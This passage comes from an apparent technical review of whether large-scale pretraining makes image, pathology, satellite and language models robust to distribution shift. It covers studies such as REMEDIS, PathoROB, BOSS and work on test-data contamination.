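This loss does not separate signs of disease from effects of the equipment. To fill in a hidden patch of a tissue slide, the network must get the shade of the stain right, so recognising the laboratory's staining helps it, as does recognising the shapes of the cells. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR give a developer more control, because the network learns to ignore whatever the developer's chosen distortions change. Azizi and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, contrast and colour of their training images,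 and for mammograms they added elastic deformations, which mimic tissue under pressure.

### REMEDIS: general images first, then medical ones

Azizi and colleagues built REMEDIS in three steps. They started with a network pretrained on JFT, Google's set of 300 million labelled general images. They then trained it with SimCLR on unlabelled medical images of the relevant kind, ranging from about 200,000 skin photographs to 50 million patches of tissue slides. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole network on labelled images for one task.

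The REMEDIS evaluation covered six tasks, each with an ordinary test and a test on data from a different clinical setting. The next table compares REMEDIS with a model that skipped the second step and had only general pretraining. Skin condition scores are the share of cases where the right answer was among the model's top three. The other scores are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

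| Task | Labelled training data | Shifted test | Ordinary test: general only → general then medical | Shifted test: general only → general then medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US remote consultations | Australian skin cancer clinics | 0.923 → 0.926 | 0.755 → 0.763 |
| Swelling of the retina | Thailand | Australia | 0.891 → 0.902 | 0.718 → 0.731 |
| Chest X-ray findings | CheXpert collection | US National Institutes of Health | 0.816 → 0.833 | 0.785 → 0.798 |
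| Cancer in lymph nodes | Breast cancer | Colorectal cancer, Austria | 0.916 → 0.954 | 0.791 → 0.876 |
| Colorectal cancer survival | Cases from 1984–2007 | Same institution, 2008–2013 | 0.699 → 0.748 | 0.664 → 0.712 |
| Breast cancer in mammograms | UK | US | 0.869 → 0.870 | 0.711 → 0.725 |

The medical pretraining step raised every score under shift, by 0.8 to 8.5 points, but mostly without shrinking the drop from the ordinary test to the shifted one. In four of the six tasks, both scores rose together, and the gap between them changed by half a point or less. The gap narrowed by 1.3 points for mammograms and by 4.7 points for cancer in lymph nodes. Azizi and colleagues did not fit a baseline of ordinary models, so effective robustness cannot be calculated for these tasks.

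The content of the unlabelled images may partly explain the lymph node result. The labelled slides showed only breast cancer cases, but the 50 million unlabelled patches came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive covering 32 groups of cancers, including colorectal cancer. The model had therefore trained on tissue related to that in the shifted test, although not on images from the Austrian hospital.

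In the paper's scores, the largest relative gain on ordinary tests is 7% over the JFT model and roughly 11.5% over a weaker baseline pretrained on ImageNet. The abstract incorrectly describes the 11.5% as a gain over "a strong supervised baseline".

### Fewer labels at a new hospital

The case for REMEDIS is stronger when a hospital can label some images of its own. Azizi and colleagues fine-tuned each model again on growing shares of labelled data from the new setting. REMEDIS needed 1% to 33% of those labels, depending on the task, to match the best supervised baseline, which used all of them. For the retinal task, it needed 93% fewer labels, according to *Foundation models in ophthalmology*, a review.

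For three tasks they could estimate how many labelled examples from the new setting a model needs to reach the range of clinicians' performance.

| Pretraining | Skin conditions | Chest X-rays | Colorectal cancer survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 369 | 11,959 | 1,826 |
| JFT only | 17 | 2,630 | 380 |
| JFT, then medical images (REMEDIS) | 0 | 1,179 | 43 |

Most of the reduction in labels needed comes from pretraining on a much larger general dataset instead of ImageNet. For chest X-rays, that change removed the need for more than 9,000 labels, and further pretraining on medical images removed the need for about 1,450 more. The second reduction is smaller, but it cut the remaining need by more than half, which matters to a hospital that pays for every label.

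On the retinal task, pretraining on the better general dataset was not enough to match REMEDIS. With all the Australian labels, REMEDIS scored 0.816, compared with 0.761 for the ImageNet model and 0.755 for the JFT model.

Azizi and colleagues also tried SimCLR on medical images without the JFT start, the closest they came to in-domain pretraining alone. Both this and the JFT start alone beat ImageNet pretraining on most tasks, in both ordinary and shifted tests. With the larger of their two networks, the JFT start alone sometimes did about as well as the full recipe, but not on every task, and not with the smaller network. The comparison leaves out mammograms and retinal images because including them would have taken too much computation. Further pretraining on medical images may therefore add little to a large, well-pretrained general model, but it will probably help a small one more.

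All of these tests used past records. Azizi and colleagues say that the savings in labels and money are estimates that exclude the other costs of bringing a system into a hospital.

### Models for one kind of medical image

Zhou and colleagues pretrained RETFound, a retinal model, on 1.6 million unlabelled retinal images using masked reconstruction. They then adapted it to diagnose eye diseases and to predict heart failure and heart attacks, sometimes with only a few hundred labels. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Glioma IDH Gene Mutation Status Using Physio-Metabolic MRI*, a brain tumour study, reports that RETFound consistently outperformed several conventional models. These gains in overall performance do not necessarily mean that RETFound loses less performance under distribution shift.

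*Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning* describes a model that learned from X-rays and their accompanying text, without labels. Its developers tested it on 39,053 images from PadChest, a dataset from a different country. Of the 57 findings with more than 50 examples, the model reached an AUC of at least 0.9 on six and at least 0.7 on 38. The developers suspect that it generalizes because free text mentions a wider variety of findings than a fixed set of labels does. The result shows that the model works to a degree on images from another country, but without a comparison to a model pretrained only on general images, it doesn't show how much in-domain pretraining contributed.

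### Do pathology models recognise the disease or the hospital?

Pathology has the most developed tests of this question. Developers have pretrained many models on small tiles cut from unlabelled tissue slides, and researchers can check what the models' features contain without training a new network.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 tiles from five cancer types and five TCGA tissue sources. They fitted separate simple classifiers to each of ten models' features to predict the cancer type and the medical centre. With features from Phikon-v2, the classifiers identified the centre correctly for 99.3% of tiles and the cancer type for 83.0%. Phikon-v2 also grouped tissue by centre. When a tile's nearest neighbours led to the wrong cancer type, those closest to it came from its own centre in more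 than 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

A classifier can have both kinds of information and still use the right one, so later work asks which of the two dominates. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced PathoROB, a benchmark that covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its robustness index looks at each tile's nearest neighbours and compares two counts: $SO$, the neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and $OS$, the neighbours with different biology from the same centre. The index is

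$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}.$$

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 models. Models pretrained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Even standardizing the stain colours and then correcting the features for each centre did not remove the loss of performance between centres.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that the index ignores tiles with no neighbour of either kind. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides, it leaves out more than half of the tiles for every pathology model. They use a margin that exists for every tile. Let $d_{SO}$ be the average distance from a tile to its five nearest neighbours with the same biology from other centres, and $d_{OS}$ the same for different biology from its own centre. The margin is

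$$\frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}.$$

If $d_{OS}=0.3$ and $d_{SO}=0.2$, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means the tile lies closer to the wrong diagnosis from its own hospital than to the right diagnosis from elsewhere. Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models and, as a control, DINOv2-B, which was trained on general images. The table shows some of their Camelyon results. Both accuracies are averaged over the classes and come from a nearest-neighbour vote.

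| Model | Pretraining images | Tumour or normal (%) | Which centre (%) | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of 0 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | Pathology | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| CONCHv1.5 | Pathology | 97.1 | 91.3 | 0.19 | 17.4 |
| UNI2-h | Pathology | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.04 | 37.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | Pathology | 95.4 | 99.9 | −0.21 | 93.2 |
| Hibou-L | Pathology | 97.1 | 100.0 | −0.44 | 99.3 |
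| DINOv2-B | General | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.05 | 34.5 |

DINOv2-B, the general model, is the least accurate of all 21 models at recognising both tumours and hospitals. Pretraining on pathology images made the other 20 better at both, and in many of them the hospital signal is stronger than the tumour signal. DINOv2-B has a higher median margin than 11 of these 20 models. The best pathology models do better than it on both tumour accuracy and margin, so in-domain pretraining can help, but it does not guarantee robustness.

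The pretraining slides may explain part of this. Most leading models learned from private collections of one institution or a few health systems, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). TCGA is more varied, with tissue from more than 140 institutions, but each of its site codes corresponds to one institution and one cancer type, so a slide's site code reveals the disease. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) notes that H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, was more robust than larger models to changes in stain and scanner.

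The margin gives some indication of how a model will perform in later use. Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on data in which the centre and the diagnosis were at first unrelated and then increasingly correlated, until the centre revealed the diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on three benchmarks when the test tiles came from centres in the training data, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new centres. The second range is the relevant one for a hospital adopting a model, and it is lower because new centres bring other changes besides the shortcut.

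Some results may also be contaminated by overlap between pretraining and test data. Midnight-12k, which was pretrained only on TCGA, ranked first of the 20 models on a benchmark built from TCGA but seventh on Camelyon. Overlap cannot fully explain this, because Midnight-12k also ranked first on an oesophageal cancer benchmark, and other models pretrained on TCGA did not have the same advantage.

### Training the hospital out of the features

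If pathology models learn the stain because their training has no signal to ignore it, matched images of the same tissue can supply that signal. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* describes a method called SPECTRA, which uses a public dataset of 46 kinds of human tissue, stained in 13 ways, with every version scanned on seven scanners.

At each training step, SPECTRA takes tiles from the same 900 places in the tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. The network must match each tile to the one from the same place under the other combination. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising either doesn't help the network choose. SPECTRA trains only adapters, which have under 5% as many parameters as the network.

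The robustness index rose for all seven models tested, including from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2, which already had the highest score. Some of this rise reflects selection, because the developers used the index to decide when to stop training. Accuracy in classifying tissue from nearest neighbours hardly changed, with average changes between −0.5 and +0.3 points. Every model also improved on average at predicting gene activity from tissue and at 38 slide classification tasks, neither of which guided the decision to stop training, but several models' confidence estimates became less accurate.

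*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports a narrower method, used while fine-tuning models to predict a lung cancer mutation. A contrastive loss on images of the same tissue from different scanners made the predictions more consistent across scanners and kept or improved their accuracy.

### Satellite images

The same choice of starting point applies to satellite models, but some of them could not start from a network trained on web photographs without a different design. Presto, a model for tasks such as mapping crops, takes a series of measurements of one pixel over time. SatCLIP takes only a latitude and a longitude and learns to match them to satellite images.

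Pretraining on satellite images does not always give the best results either. *PANGAEA* (2024) compares satellite models on tasks such as outlining objects and detecting change, across several sensors and resolutions, and includes tests with few labels and with shifts between domains. It finds that specialized baselines are usually competitive with the pretrained models. A developer with enough labels for one task may therefore do as well without a satellite foundation model.

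Satellite models also differ widely in where their pretraining images come from. Prithvi learned only from the contiguous United States, and several others learned from areas around the world's 10,000 largest cities, on the assumption that land is most varied there. Purohit, Muhawenayo and colleagues (2025) tested such choices in *How Does the Spatial Distribution of Pre-training Data Affect Geospatial Foundation Models?* They pretrained Presto and SatCLIP on equal amounts of data from different places, then trained a simple classifier on 100 labelled examples from one continent at a time. The task was to tell cropland from other land for Presto, and to identify the ecological zone for SatCLIP. The table gives F1 scores, averaged here over six continents.

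| Where the pretraining data came from | Presto, cropland | SatCLIP, ecological zones |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Random points on land | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Balanced by continent | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Balanced by ecological zone | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Around large cities | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Untouched forest only | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The three global samples did about equally well. Pretraining only on forest was hardly better than no pretraining for Presto and slightly worse than none for SatCLIP. Pretraining only on cities was as good as using a global sample for Presto but seven points worse for SatCLIP. SatCLIP's only input is coordinates, so its performance probably drops more when whole regions are missing from its pretraining. With thousands of labels instead of 100, most of the differences disappeared.

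This tests ordinary accuracy, because the labelled and test examples always came from the same continent. The global samples covered all six continents, so no model was tested on a region missing from its training data. Measuring robustness to a shift between regions would require leaving a continent out of both the pretraining data and the labelled examples, then testing on it.

The closest evidence on shifts over time comes from Ramanujan and colleagues' results on fMoW, which tests models on satellite images from later years than the training images. General pretraining added no effective robustness there, and it is still unknown whether satellite pretraining would do better.

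## Does varied pretraining make language models robust in the same way?

Developers pretrain language models on web text much as OpenAI pretrained CLIP on web images, and the results are similar in some respects. Under distribution shift, fine-tuned models lose accuracy in a predictable way, special robustness methods add little, and models used without fine-tuning keep more of their accuracy. But few text studies vary the pretraining data, so there is less evidence that its variety causes the robustness. Overlap between training and test data is also a bigger worry for text, because so many test questions are on the web.

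### Shifts in text

Text can differ from a model's training data in topic, source, language, dialect or question format. Word meanings also change. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested 13 models on shifts in topic, vocabulary and writing style. One task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden words, was fine-tuned on telephone conversations. It scored 81.4% on those, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. When judging how similar two sentences are, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored over 35% lower under shift, while RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained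 on more text, scored slightly higher.

Larger versions of BERT were no more robust than smaller ones, but RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data, though they did not vary size and variety separately. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, since the older, less robust networks used word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while BERT was trained on about 3 billion.

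These results measure the drop in accuracy, not effective robustness, and some of the shifts may have been mild. The advantage of pretraining also depends on the data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when exposed to noisy data.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

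Spurious features occur in text too. In MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, a second sentence that shares most of its words with the first usually follows from it. A model can therefore score well by counting shared words. The HANS test includes sentence pairs where this pattern fails. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists", although every word of the second sentence is in the first.

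Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where random guessing gives about 50% accuracy. They also fine-tuned models to recognise paraphrases in pairs of Quora questions and tested them on a shifted dataset, PAWS, which contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

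| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Quora pairs (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, random start | None | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining helped a lot on HANS and hardly at all on PAWS. Tu and colleagues traced the gain on HANS to a small number of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, MNLI. In 727 of its 393,000 training examples, the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Among all the examples in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, the researchers removed those with the most word overlap between the two. After they had removed 6.4% of the data this way, most pretrained models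 did no better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did no harm.

The researchers conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from a few counterexamples but does not enable "extrapolation" to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data. When they fine-tuned directly on the shifted tests, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS probably takes more counterexamples to learn because its sentences are longer and more complex.

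These results partly agree with the rule of thumb from Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pretraining does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. The pretrained models failed without counterexamples, as the rule predicts, but with a few hundred they did much better than a model trained from scratch, which the rule does not predict. Longer fine-tuning also helped. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. In the image experiments by Andreassen and colleagues, effective robustness instead peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined.

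### Question answering and the trend line

The closest parallel to the ImageNet studies is *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022), which tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. The in-distribution test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 datasets included questions about news, Amazon reviews, medical articles and film plots. The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

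As with image classifiers, a model's score on SQuAD predicted its score under distribution shift, and the relationship was linear on the logit scale. Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD fell on the same line regardless of architecture or size. Two methods designed to improve robustness did not move models off this line, and neither did methods that train only a few parameters.

Models that answered without fine-tuning, either zero-shot or through in-context learning with a few worked examples in the prompt, were well above the line. Fine-tuning large GPT models on more examples, from 16 up to 1,024, steadily reduced their effective robustness, as fine-tuning on ImageNet does for CLIP. Also as with CLIP, the more robust models were not always more useful. The best model on SQuAD scored over ten points higher there than the best in-context model, and the two did about equally well under shift.

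The pattern did not hold on SearchQA, which uses *Jeopardy!* questions. Zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage there, apart from two of the large ones. The architectures also had different pretraining data, so Awadalla and colleagues could not test the effect of variety. SQuAD is not an in-distribution test for a zero-shot language model, just as ImageNet is not one for CLIP. Shi and colleagues showed that much of CLIP's effective robustness disappears once the baseline includes a test drawn from CLIP's training data, and the same could be true of these language models.

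### Large models against fine-tuned ones

Some of the early text tests were too easy. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that on 14 common pairs of training and test sets, fine-tuned models that scored over 90% on the standard test did not break down on the shifted one. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a harder benchmark, BOSS, which covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted ones that differ in source and meaning. A model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, but only 49.9% on tweets, so BOSS includes the tweets and leaves out IMDb.

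The researchers tested five robustness methods, and only one beat standard fine-tuning on more than half of the datasets. They then compared fine-tuned models with large language models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a leading model at the time. The table gives text-davinci-003's results when the prompt included worked examples. The scores under shift are averages over each task's three shifted datasets.

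| Task | Ordinary test: fine-tuned small model | Ordinary test: text-davinci-003 | Under shift: fine-tuned small model | Under shift: text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 84.6 | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Finding names in text | 79.9 | 48.6 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

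The fine-tuned models did best on every ordinary test, and the large model did best under shift on four of the five tasks. But Yuan and colleagues chose the shifted datasets partly because fine-tuned models of the same kind did badly on them, which favours any other model in the comparison. ImageNet-A has the same bias because it consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

BOSS also shows that the linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift is less reliable for text than for images. It held for sentiment analysis and named entity recognition. In natural language inference, accuracy under shift first fell as ordinary accuracy rose, then improved. On one test of toxic comment detection, it fell throughout. Effective robustness is measured against that relationship, so it means little for such tasks.

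Yuan and colleagues add that nobody can be sure which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for a model pretrained on huge public collections. They regard a shift as confirmed only when the test data appeared after the model's training data.

### Varying the training text under control

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by generating all the training data themselves. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small transformers on artificial sequences that mix facts with filler. A fact is a pair of symbols that belong together, as "France" and "Paris" do. A template is a set of rules for generating filler, with two slots for the pair. They used 100 facts and 10 templates.

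The researchers varied the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At a share of 0.2, a model trains on each fact in two of the ten templates and is tested out of distribution on the other eight. At 0.9, it trains on nine and is tested on the tenth. Each fact appears about equally often at every setting, so only the variety changes. A completion is correct if it contains the right second symbol and no other fact symbol.

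At every level of variety, models eventually recalled each fact perfectly in the templates it had appeared in during training. Their recall on unseen combinations of facts and templates depended on the level of variety.

- At 0.2 or below, recall failed in two of the three designs, and further training did not help. The exception was the design in which the slots were in the same place in every template, so position alone told the model where the fact was.
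- At intermediate levels, recall was best after a short training run of about 3,000 steps.
- At high levels, recall was worse at 3,000 steps but kept improving, and by 16,000 steps it had recovered.

With more variety, recall takes longer to improve because the model has to separate each fact from more contexts. Behnia and colleagues traced the delay to the network's last layer, which turns features into a prediction of the next symbol. When they froze this layer at values copied from a model already trained on varied data, recall improved at the same pace at every level of variety from 0.5 to 0.9. The failure at low variety came from poor features instead, since retraining only the last layer on varied data hardly helped.

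A new last layer trained on low-variety data generalized perfectly when it used features learned from varied data, but letting the features change too lowered performance. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that a linear probe on good image features can generalize better than a fully fine-tuned network.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a related effect of vocabulary size. Its training data tied particular symbols to particular roles in a rule to varying degrees, and the test reversed those roles. Models trained with 100 symbols failed the test when the tie was complete, while models with a larger vocabulary passed however strong the tie was. Like the threshold that Goddard and colleagues found for in-context learning, these results come from artificial tasks. The filler in the main experiments of *Facts in Stats* used only three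 symbols, making it far simpler than real language.

### Test questions in the training data

When a developer has the training text, it can search for test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a method that cuts each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and looks for each string in a collection of web text. The overlap is

$$\eta=\frac{\text{strings found in the collection}}{\text{all strings in the question}} .$$

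A question counts as clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. A question with 150 strings, 120 of them on the web, would be dirty.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a similar search of the models' training data. The highest rate of overlap was 0.026% of documents. This low rate may understate the problem, because one document can contain a whole benchmark and the search could not find paraphrases or translations. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of search misses paraphrased questions, which still raise scores. Most developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot search it.

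Retraining without the overlap gives stronger evidence. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed every text that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark (0.13% of 630 million texts) and trained a model from scratch on a selection from the rest. A method for choosing training text still beat random choice, so exact overlap did not explain its advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about CLIP after removing the training images closest to the test sets. Neither experiment rules out domain contamination.

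### Questions newer than the training data

Another approach is to test a model on material published after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. The results are mixed.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their cutoff than on the full set; the largest drop was 3.99%. Accuracy also fell after the cutoff in *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting events. But in *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on newer questions, although the newest models had very few of them (three for GPT-5.4). *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings, also has small samples and shows no consistent advantage for older findings after accounting for difficulty.

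Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, show that the way a question is written can determine the result. They made two kinds of question from maths and physics papers dated May 2023 to June 2025. A language model wrote the first kind, which required more than five steps of reasoning. The second kind blanked out words in a paper's abstract. They also rewrote existing questions about news events from Wikipedia without changing the answers.

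| Questions | Models | Change in accuracy after the cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions written from papers | 8 | +2.2 on average |
| Blanks in the abstracts of the same set of papers | 3 | −0.7 to −2.3 |
| News events, original wording | 3 | −1.0 to −7.6 |
| News events, rewritten | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

A drop after the cutoff is therefore weak evidence of test overlap, because the model may simply not know about recent events. *LiveMedBench* names both causes for its drop and does not separate their effects.

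The absence of a drop also doesn't prove that there was no overlap. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2 and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each of the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions. The model had trained on the papers in both cases, but apparently drew on them directly much less when the question was reworded. The sample is small, and the method only approximates influence.

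Overlap with training data is therefore most likely to be a problem in tests that reuse published wording. It is less likely to be one for newly written reasoning questions, where older sources gave no measurable advantage. But as with time-series forecasts, a newer test does not necessarily cover a new domain. A maths paper from 2025 has much in common with one from 2023, and *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could check some recently published claims using facts from before their cutoff. Success on recent questions shows that a model can handle new examples of familiar kinds of text, but not that it is robust to unfamiliar kinds.

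### The missing experiment

The LAION-Natural experiment trained CLIP on images with nearly all drawings removed, then tested it. None of the language-model studies above does the same for text, for example by removing all legal documents from a web-scale collection, retraining, and testing on contracts. Without such an experiment, it is unclear whether large models are robust to shift because of general skill or because they trained on every kind of text in the tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) cites studies in which models asked to learn new functions often fell back on similar ones from pretraining, which suggests that familiarity matters.

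*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes the difficulty of defining out-of-distribution text for heavily pretrained models. It instead uses a small model trained from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so misspelled words were sure to be new to the model. Removing a kind of text at web scale would cost far more, but sorting the data might be easier than it was for images, since a document's web address often shows whether it is a court filing, a news report or a forum post. Dialect would be harder to isolate, and neither BOSS nor the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues and Awadalla and colleagues measure it separately.

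## Which distribution shifts does large-scale pretraining leave unsolved?

Some of the older shifts are close to solved, at least in raw accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the best model in the DINOv3 comparison scores 89.0%, close to the estimated human accuracy. Pretrained models have had more trouble with misleading patterns in their training data, photographs of poorer homes, and some simple changes to an image's geometry.

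### Biases in the fine-tuning data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways to test their rule of thumb that pretraining helps with new kinds of input but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers on each version and compared them with the same network trained from scratch.

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Are the test images a new kind? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
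|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | No | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are four times as common as the other 500 | The frequencies are reversed | No | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | Random tint | Yes | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Yes | Substantial |

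Changing the strength of the bias made little difference, except that the pretrained models showed some effective robustness when 90% of the fine-tuning images had the tint of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that they were almost a new kind of image, and that pretraining helped the models learn more from the few available. They think the same explanation applies to the language models that Tu and colleagues tested, which learned from a few hundred counterexamples.

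Fine-tuning zero-shot CLIP with a very low learning rate or for a short time also preserved effective robustness on the spurious tint, but the resulting models were generally less accurate on both the ordinary and the shifted images.

Real shifts are harder to sort, because a set of sketches may include some that look nearly photographic. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in a shifted test set. They used it to estimate how much more likely each test image $x$ was under ImageNet's distribution than under the test set's:

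$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)}=\frac{p(\text{ref}\mid x)}{p(\text{shift}\mid x)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{shift})}{p(\text{ref})}.$$

The classifier supplies the probabilities that depend on $x$, and the final fraction corrects for the sizes of the two sets. If the sets are the same size and the classifier gives an image a 10% chance of coming from ImageNet, the ratio is $0.1/0.9\approx 0.11$. An image counted as a new kind if its ratio was below 0.2.

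On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the new kinds of image than on the familiar ones, as the rule predicts. But only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 renditions counted as familiar, so the comparison relies on few familiar images.

ImageNetV2 fits the rule less well. None of the 55 models had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on it, although the largest had learned from two billion image-text pairs. The classifier labelled 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 images as new, yet pretraining hardly helped on those either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the ImageNetV2 images are harder rather than different in kind, and they found it difficult to tell the two groups apart by eye. The classifier may detect small differences that don't matter for recognising objects. If so, its labels alone aren't enough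 to predict where pretraining will help.

### Correcting a known bias

If pretraining and bias correction fix different errors, a model should gain from both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on fMoW, using training images from 2002 to 2012 and shifted test images from 2016 and 2017. Some regions have few training images, so the researchers measured accuracy in the region where each model did worst. Their correction method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only a network's last layer on data in which every region has equal weight.

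Pretraining and reweighting each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. The two methods corrected mostly different test images. The reweighting used labelled images from an out-of-distribution validation set, which a developer may not have. Ramanujan and colleagues had found that pretraining gave no effective robustness on fMoW, and differences in the pretrained model, the fine-tuning or the accuracy measure could explain why the two studies disagree.

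The other remedy is to remove the bias from the fine-tuning data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model trained to recognise blond hair can therefore use gender as a shortcut and fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave it very little effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and hair colour.

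Cohen-Wang and colleagues then took 32 portraits of women and used an image-editing model to turn blond hair dark or dark hair blond, changing nothing else. CLIP fine-tuned on the 64 original and edited images was both accurate and robust, even though none of them showed men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits were also robust but needed many more of them to become accurate. Pretraining apparently let CLIP extend the rule from women to men, and the small dataset made gender useless for predicting hair color.

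The figure of 64 understates the work involved. To choose the training settings, the researchers repeatedly drew small datasets from a pool of 16,000 original and edited portraits, and used existing outlines of the hair in each picture. They also knew which feature was spurious, which a developer often won't know.

### Spurious features in web images

Using CLIP without fine-tuning avoids the biases of a fine-tuning set, but not the biases of the web images it was trained on. For example, most polar bear photos online show the bears on snow. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test for finding such biases. It contains photos of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass.

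CLIP models lost accuracy on CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds whatever their architecture or pretraining data, while the same backgrounds had limited effect on ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues also found that larger networks and higher-quality pretraining data reduced the problem. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering the internal representations of image models, uses CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds as its test set.

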